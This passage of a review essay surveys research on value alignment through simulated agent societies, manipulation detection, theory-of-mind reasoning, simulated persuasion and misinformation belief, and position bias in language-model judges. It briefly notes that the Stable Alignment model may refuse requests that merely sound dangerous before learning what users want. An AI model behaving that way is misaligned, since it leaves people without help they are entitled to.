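People rated the models' answers from 1 to 10 on 200 questions, and again on an adversarial version of the test that attached a bad answer to each question:

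| Model | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| Stable Alignment without realignment | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT | 7.72 | 8.43 |

DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and RRHF trains it on ranked lists of answers. The team gave all the rival methods except ChatGPT the simulation data and the same 7-billion-parameter base model. In a separate survey of 206 Americans, Stable Alignment scored 5.52 out of 7 for harmlessness and ChatGPT scored 5.69, but respondents found Stable Alignment more engaging. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, rose from 33.7 to 34.2.

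The adversarial result is the paper's most striking, but it also needs the most caution, because the test attaches a bad answer to a question, as the realignment stage does in training. Without that stage, Stable Alignment scored 6.59, only 0.35 above RRHF, so most of its advantage comes from training on this format. Real attackers use many other tricks, such as role play. The test may not be hard for a well-trained model, since both ChatGPT and Stable Alignment scored higher on it than on the ordinary questions, perhaps because the attached answer makes it more obvious that a request is harmful. But realignment's benefit isn't limited to this attack, since it also improved results on tests in other formats. For example, it raised the score on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 0.47 to 0.53.

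### Whose values the agents passed on

The agents' prompts make it hard to accept Liu and colleagues' claim that the simulation models how people acquire values by talking to each other. Each prompt contains the agent's number and one of its past answers, but no age, religion, country or politics, and every agent in a society runs on the same language model. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of what a varied group of people would accept. The prompts also define the "shared social values" in advance as giving harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful answers, so the agents practised applying the researchers' standard and had no chance to arrive at their own. Human raters in the final evaluation received the same definition.

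OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-003, GPT-4 and ChatGPT with human feedback, so Stable Alignment may largely have copied their behaviour into a smaller model. The team partly tested this by using only agents such as text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without a reward model. The resulting model scored almost the same on ordinary questions, 7.31 instead of 7.35. But the team doesn't say whether ChatGPT still rated the answers in that version. If it did, OpenAI's human feedback still influenced the data.

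A more revealing experiment replaced the society with a single agent. The resulting model scored 7.22 on ordinary questions, achieving 93% of the full society's improvement over Alpaca. On toxic prompts, where a higher score is better, Alpaca scored 10.6, the model trained with one agent 11.5 and the model trained with the full society 13.7. Interaction between agents seems to help considerably against toxic prompts, but it adds little on ordinary questions, where learning from a stronger model explains most of the gain. The team's results with Google's PaLM 2 fit this explanation. Stable Alignment raised the weaker of two versions from 6.21 to 7.49 but the stronger only from 7.33 to 7.55, so a current model would probably gain little.

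Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulation treats norms as fixed, although values change, and that they worked almost entirely in English. They warn that publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream judgements. As remedies, they suggest giving agents access to search engines and building some agents from models trained on the writing of underrepresented communities. The model also answers one message at a time, so it may refuse a request that merely sounds dangerous before finding out what the user wants.

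### Simulation and disagreement in later work

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) also trains a model using a simulated social world, but without a society of separate agents. In its simulator, MATRIX, one model plays all the characters affected by a user's request and predicts what would happen to them. For the cash register question, it might play the thief, the cashier and the shop's owner. The feedback comes from these predicted consequences, whereas Stable Alignment used ratings against a written standard. This reduces the dependence on a stronger model's judgments, but the model can only simulate harms it has already learned about, and it still has to classify which consequences are bad.

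Simulated people can also differ from real ones in ways that matter for training. The agents in MOSAIC preferred true news, so a model that learned from agents like them would be exposed to fewer of the bad habits it has to handle in real users.

Other researchers have questioned the goal of a single set of shared values. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, argues that most alignment work treats human preferences as if everyone had the same ones. The political split among the raters of Second Thoughts is a small example of what this assumption hides, because an average rating can't show that one group liked the answers less. *MVPBench* (2025) offers a benchmark and a fine-tuning method for diverse values, to support models that adapt to individual users. Such models would address the complaint about mainstream norms more directly than adding more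 agents to the grid would, but developers would have to choose which of a user's values a model should decline to follow.

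## How well do language models reason about people, and what happens when they interact?

Stable Alignment used language models both as members of a society and as raters of one another's answers. This works only if models understand people reasonably well and if their ratings reflect the answers themselves. Other papers the group published in 2024 and 2025 make it possible to check both conditions.

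### Spotting manipulation in a conversation

Manipulative remarks can be polite, so a filter for abusive language will miss many of them. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts to test whether language models do better. They define mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. A model first decides whether a dialogue contains manipulation. It then names the technique, from a list of 11 that includes intimidation and feigning innocence, and the weakness the manipulator exploits, from a list of five that includes naivety and low self-esteem.

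Seventeen college students labelled the dialogues, three to each. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.596 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is unsurprising for a subjective question. All three labellers agreed on 2,915 dialogues.

GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that all three students considered free of manipulation, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 flagged 895. Wang and colleagues noticed that the models tend to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation. On a test set containing both kinds of dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo was right 65.7% of the time, or 72.4% after seeing three examples. About 69% of those dialogues are manipulative, so a program that always answered "manipulative" would have beaten the first score and come close to the second.

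Fine-tuning a larger Llama 2 on MentalManip raised its accuracy to 76.8%. Fine-tuning it on existing datasets about toxicity, stress and depression helped little, which suggests that manipulation is a separate problem. Identifying the manipulation technique was even harder. GPT-4 Turbo found 87.5% of the cases of playing the victim, but only 5.6% of the dialogues it gave that label were actual cases.

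The models may raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found many of their dialogues by asking GPT-4 Turbo to flag manipulative ones and then filtering its choices, so the dataset probably contains unusually many dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo misclassifies. Film characters also speak more dramatically than most people. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) instead uses conversations among several people on reality shows, although producers edit those for drama too. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) uses even less scripted material, 5,000 dialogues from web videos that include hesitations and interruptions. MentalManip's scores come from models that are several generations old, so the dataset will stay useful longer than the scores.

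### Inferring what someone believes and wants

Recognising manipulation requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) studied a much simpler case, in which a person looks for household objects in a simulated apartment. The test has 134 videos with written descriptions and 600 questions about what the person is looking for or where they think it is.

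Their program, a Bayesian planner, reasons backwards from actions to mental states. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a belief about where things are. After every action it updates the belief to include what the person has just seen, and asks a language model how likely the action would be if the hypothesis were true. The probability of a hypothesis is proportional to

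P(goal) × P(first belief) × the product over all steps of [P(action | goal, belief) × P(new belief | old belief, scene)]

Suppose James opens a basket, sees a pear and walks to a cabinet. He may want the pear or a bottle of wine, and the two goals start out equally likely. If he was equally likely to open the basket under both goals, that step leaves the odds even. If walking away has a probability of 0.6 for someone who wants wine and 0.1 for someone who wants the pear, wine becomes six times as likely as the pear, or about 86%. Each further action multiplies the ratio again. The language model therefore only has to estimate how likely each action is under each goal, and the formula combines the estimates.

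Large models know more about the world, but training them for this task is expensive. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 simulated videos and used the change in its behaviour to steer a large one:

P_steered(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, trained(action) / P_small, untrained(action)

If training doubled the small model's probability for an action, the software also doubles the large model's probability for that action, then rescales the large model's probabilities to add up to 1. The large model needs no further training.

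The planner's best version used a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, steered by one with 8 billion. It beat the best earlier method by 4.6 percentage points but remained well behind people:

| Percentage correct, video and text | Beliefs | Goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 |
| Bayesian planner | 87.1 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Best earlier method | 80.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4V | 55.3 | 34.7 | 44.0 |

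Most of the improvement came from training the small model. The small model scored 65.2% before training and 75.7% after when the planner used it alone. Adding a large model with 50 times as many parameters raised the score by the remaining 5.6 points. The planner also scored about 80% in five settings that were not in its training, including a medieval castle and outer space.

Moving from an apartment to a castle is a much smaller change than moving to conversation. The method works because people looking for wine tend to go where they think the wine is, so their actions reveal their goals. Manipulators choose words that hide their goals, so a planner for dialogue would have to consider that a friendly remark may be evidence of an unfriendly aim. The 81.3% result is good evidence that breaking the problem into steps helps with goal-directed movement, but little evidence of how the same models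 would do on MentalManip.

### Simulating an argument

Models can also stand in for people. In persuasion research this would save the cost of recruiting and labelling, and would let researchers study unethical persuasion without subjecting anyone to it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication is All You Need*, found that two models left to argue tend to repeat themselves, drift off topic and agree too politely. Their framework divides the work among six kinds of agent:

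1. A persuader and a persuadee write the dialogue, each with an assigned position.
2. A quality monitor sends back remarks that are incomplete, repetitive or off topic.
3. A refinement agent cuts softening phrases such as "I understand your concerns".
4. An annotation agent scores from 0 to 1 how far each speaker's view has shifted since the start.
5. A regulation agent checks that every shift follows from what came before, asks for new arguments and decides when to stop.
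6. A final agent smooths the whole dialogue.

The monitor and the regulation agent ran on GPT-4, and the others ran on GPT-3.5. In one scenario, the persuader had to talk the persuadee into picking flowers in a cemetery.

To check whether the model's remarks sounded human, the team had two native speakers rewrite 400 of them and asked annotators which version the model had written. The annotators were right 51 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the rewriters had to keep the original meaning, so the test compared wording rather than argument. A person trying to get someone to pick flowers in a cemetery might say something entirely different from what the model said. When annotators rated whole dialogues from 1 to 3, the lowest score, 2.34, was for introducing new information or arguments.

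The speakers also switched sides and back for no good reason. In a follow-up, *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the team gave the speakers profiles from eight countries, including Bangladesh, Germany, Japan and Russia. The topics came from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about issues such as immigration and duties to parents. Mentioning the profile only at the start did little. The better version repeated it at every turn and had the monitor send back any remark that conflicted with the typical views of the speaker's country. Another version also had each speaker use their country's language.

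Dialogues from the original framework lasted 8.1 rounds on average, about 2.2 of which were spent on swings between positions. With repeated profiles, the speakers first agreed after 7.9 of 9.6 rounds, and in the multilingual version after 7.8 of 8.4, which left less time for reversals. The share of remarks with concrete evidence rose from 3.9% in the original framework to 23.4% with repeated profiles and 25.5% in the multilingual version. Annotators also rated how consistently speakers kept to their roles, but this score did not improve. It was 2.97 out of 3 for the original framework, 2.85 with repeated profiles and 2.79 in the multilingual version, differences small enough to be chance. The original framework supplied few of the 208 dialogues, so comparisons with it are imprecise.

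The fix also has a drawback. These agents have nationalities, unlike the agents in Stable Alignment's society, but a monitor that rejects atypical views removes the Bangladeshis who disagree with most Bangladeshis. People whose views are unusual for their country are especially relevant to a study of persuasion, since they may have been persuaded of something.

Neither framework measures whether a real person would change their mind. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded people's beliefs repeatedly during conversations with language models. The models persuaded people in both text and speech, on both general and personal topics. Participants fell into two groups according to how their beliefs changed from turn to turn. Models that Moore simply prompted to play the person being persuaded did not reproduce these patterns.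 Vosoughi's group gives its agents more elaborate instructions, so the finding may not apply fully to them, but any claim that they change their minds as people do needs evidence. For now, the group's simulated dialogues are better suited to studying the arguments models produce than to predicting which ones would persuade people.

### Simulating belief in misinformation

A questionnaire is easier to simulate than a conversation because each simulated person answers once and nobody has to respond. The group's work on simulated questionnaires also returns to misinformation, the subject of the 2018 *Science* study. In *Simulated Misinformation Susceptibility (SMISTS)*, Ma, Deng and colleagues (2024) wanted a quick way to test "psychological inoculations", exercises that prepare people to resist misinformation. Testing these exercises on volunteers is slow and exposes the volunteers to false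 claims.

GPT-3.5 wrote 160 life stories. The team specified only one trait in each, such as being elderly or distrusting scientists, and let GPT-3.5 invent the rest, because models given a list of traits tend to produce caricatures. GPT-4 then read a story and, answering as that person, rated from 1 to 7 how accurate a claim was or how willing they would be to share it. The claims concerned Covid-19, the war in Ukraine, the 2020 US election, genetically modified food and climate change. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused to answer between 6 and 17 of 30 questions with three older ways of describing a person, but none with life stories.

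GPT-4 gave nearly the same answers in repeated runs, with correlations of at least 0.89. But consistent answers can still caricature people, so comparing them with real people's answers is a better test. For Covid-19, the team used an earlier survey by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues. In both the simulation and the survey, older people and women were less likely to believe false claims. The coefficients for age were −0.30 in the simulation and −0.21 in the survey, and those for being female were −0.18 and −0.16. Trust in scientists had a weaker effect in the simulation, −0.10 instead of −0.24. The coefficients for education had opposite signs, but both were small.

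GPT-4's training data may have included information about those surveys, so the team also used claims that Snopes had checked less than a week before, and gave them to 200 real participants. Average scores were close to the simulation's, and most traits had similar effects. Education was again an exception, since more educated participants believed more of the false claims, whereas in the simulation education made little difference or reduced belief. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because 67.5% of their sample had at least a bachelor's degree. That is plausible, but if the sample is too skewed to count against the simulation on education, it is also weak support for the simulation's other results. The participants were mostly young and left-leaning as well, while the simulated group was balanced by design, so one would not necessarily expect their averages to match.

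The team also makes the simulation hard to refute. Where published studies disagree about a trait, they count a match with one study as support and treat a mismatch with another as harmless. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) set a stricter test. They built simulated respondents from the profiles of real people in three surveys, compared the answers, and concluded that the models overstate attitudes and ignore networks. Ignoring networks matters particularly for sharing, because whether someone passes on a rumour may depend on who they know. Ma and colleagues themselves describe the method as a sandbox that cannot replace human participants. The right use for it is to discard weak ideas before a trial with people.

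### When the order of the answers decides

Developers also use language models instead of human raters to compare other models' answers. These judges' verdicts can also serve as rewards in training. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) examined position bias, a known fault in which a judge prefers an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. They tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families in more than 150,000 comparisons, covering general questions (MT-Bench) and software development (DevBench).

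**Repetition stability** is the share of trials in which a judge gives its most common answer to the same prompt. A judge that picks A, A and B scores two thirds. A low score would mean that changes of verdict are noise.

**Position consistency** is the share of comparisons in which the same answer wins after the two answers swap places.

**Preference fairness** shows which position benefits, from −1 (always the first) through 0 (neither) to 1 (always the later one). Let *r* and *p* be the numbers of inconsistent pairs that favour the later and the first position. The raw score is

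*r* × *r*/(*r* + *p*) − *p* × *p*/(*r* + *p*)

and the team rescales it by the lowest and highest values possible. If 20 of 100 pairs are inconsistent, 15 favouring the later answer and 5 the first, the raw score is 11.25 − 1.25 = 10. The possible range is −100 to 100, so preference fairness is 0.10.

Capable judges mostly scored above 0.9 for stability, so their position bias is not random. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest position consistency on MT-Bench, 0.82, meaning that swapping the answers changed the outcome in 18% of comparisons. GPT-4o scored 0.76 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.57, but Haiku scored only 0.23 on DevBench. GPT-4 slightly favoured the later answer on MT-Bench and the first on DevBench, so a fixed correction would not work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell to 0.67 when it had three answers to choose from, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34.

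Shi and colleagues report that judges are most consistent when one answer is much better than the other, but their method partly guarantees this result. They infer the difference in quality from the judges' own verdicts and count every inconsistent pair as a tie. With two answers, the measured gap can therefore be at most half the position consistency. A judge with a consistency of 0.6 could not show a gap above 0.3 even if one model's answers were always far better. Human ratings of quality would show how much of the relationship is real. If it holds, model judges are least reliable at comparing models of similar quality, which is often the comparison developers care about.

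The order of the answers still affects newer judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, but only the GPT-4o-mini result is statistically significant. All four are small, cheap models, so these figures may overstate the bias of the strongest current models. A simple precaution is to ask for every verdict twice, once in each order, which doubles the cost.

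### Debates and panels of judges

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether several language models acting as judges correct one another. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

In a debate, one model acts as the judge, scoring two answers and explaining its scores. A critic, whose instructions encourage it to disagree, responds with its own assessment. The judge then keeps or revises its verdict, and the exchange runs for three rounds. In the other arrangement, two to four models judge independently, and a meta-judge reads their verdicts and either selects the best one or writes its own.

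The team measured four biases by changing the prompt and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the answers (position bias), lengthened one without improving it (verbosity bias), added that most people preferred one (bandwagon bias), or had the judges work through the problem first (chain-of-thought bias). The results for DeepSeek-V3 on MT-Bench are typical, with higher numbers meaning less bias:

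| Consistency | Alone | Debate, round 1 | Debate, round 3 | Meta-judge, four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.825 |
| Verbosity | 0.746 | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| Bandwagon | 0.748 | 0.721 | 0.719 | 0.733 |
| Chain of thought | 0.883 | 0.758 | 0.717 | 0.873 |

Here DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, and the meta-judge wrote its own verdict. Across all pairings, consistency dropped after the first round of debate and did not recover. Meta-judges' results were usually within 2% of single judges'. They did somewhat worse when they read only two verdicts and improved with more, particularly on position bias. A meta-judge is therefore less prone to bias than a debate, but not clearly better than one good judge.

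Some of the drop may come from noise rather than bias. A debate has more steps at which chance can change the outcome, and a critic that is supposed to disagree adds more variation. Shi and colleagues repeated identical prompts to rule out chance for single judges, and debates need the same check before one can attribute the whole drop to bias. The chain-of-thought measure is also doubtful, because a judge that changes its verdict after thinking may have corrected a mistake.

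Ma and colleagues then added an agent without position bias. It was an older Qwen model with PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its prompt so that the order of the answers has no effect. With this agent as critic, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on MT-Bench reached 0.831 after three rounds, compared with 0.793 alone and 0.648 when it debated itself. Llama 3.3 70B benefited less, reaching 0.821 on MT-Bench compared with 0.814 alone. On the second dataset, its consistency was still lower than without any debate, at 0.788 compared with 0.823. So the debiased critic mostly prevented the harm that debate would otherwise have done. The main experiments don't include a debate with the ordinary version of the same Qwen model, so PINE may not account for all of the improvement. Adding the agent to a meta-judge's panel made little difference, because the meta-judge did not favour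 its verdicts over the others.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured how easily one model sways another, using more recent models than those in the debates. The effect depended heavily on the pair and the situation. Gemini 3.1 had a significant positive effect on Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, in two settings and a negative one in a third. Grok 4.20 had no significant effect on Gemma 4 in the first setting. In the third, neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 had any measurable effect on Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini. A panel's behaviour is therefore hard to predict from testing each model alone, and developers who rely on a panel would have to test the combination they intend to use.
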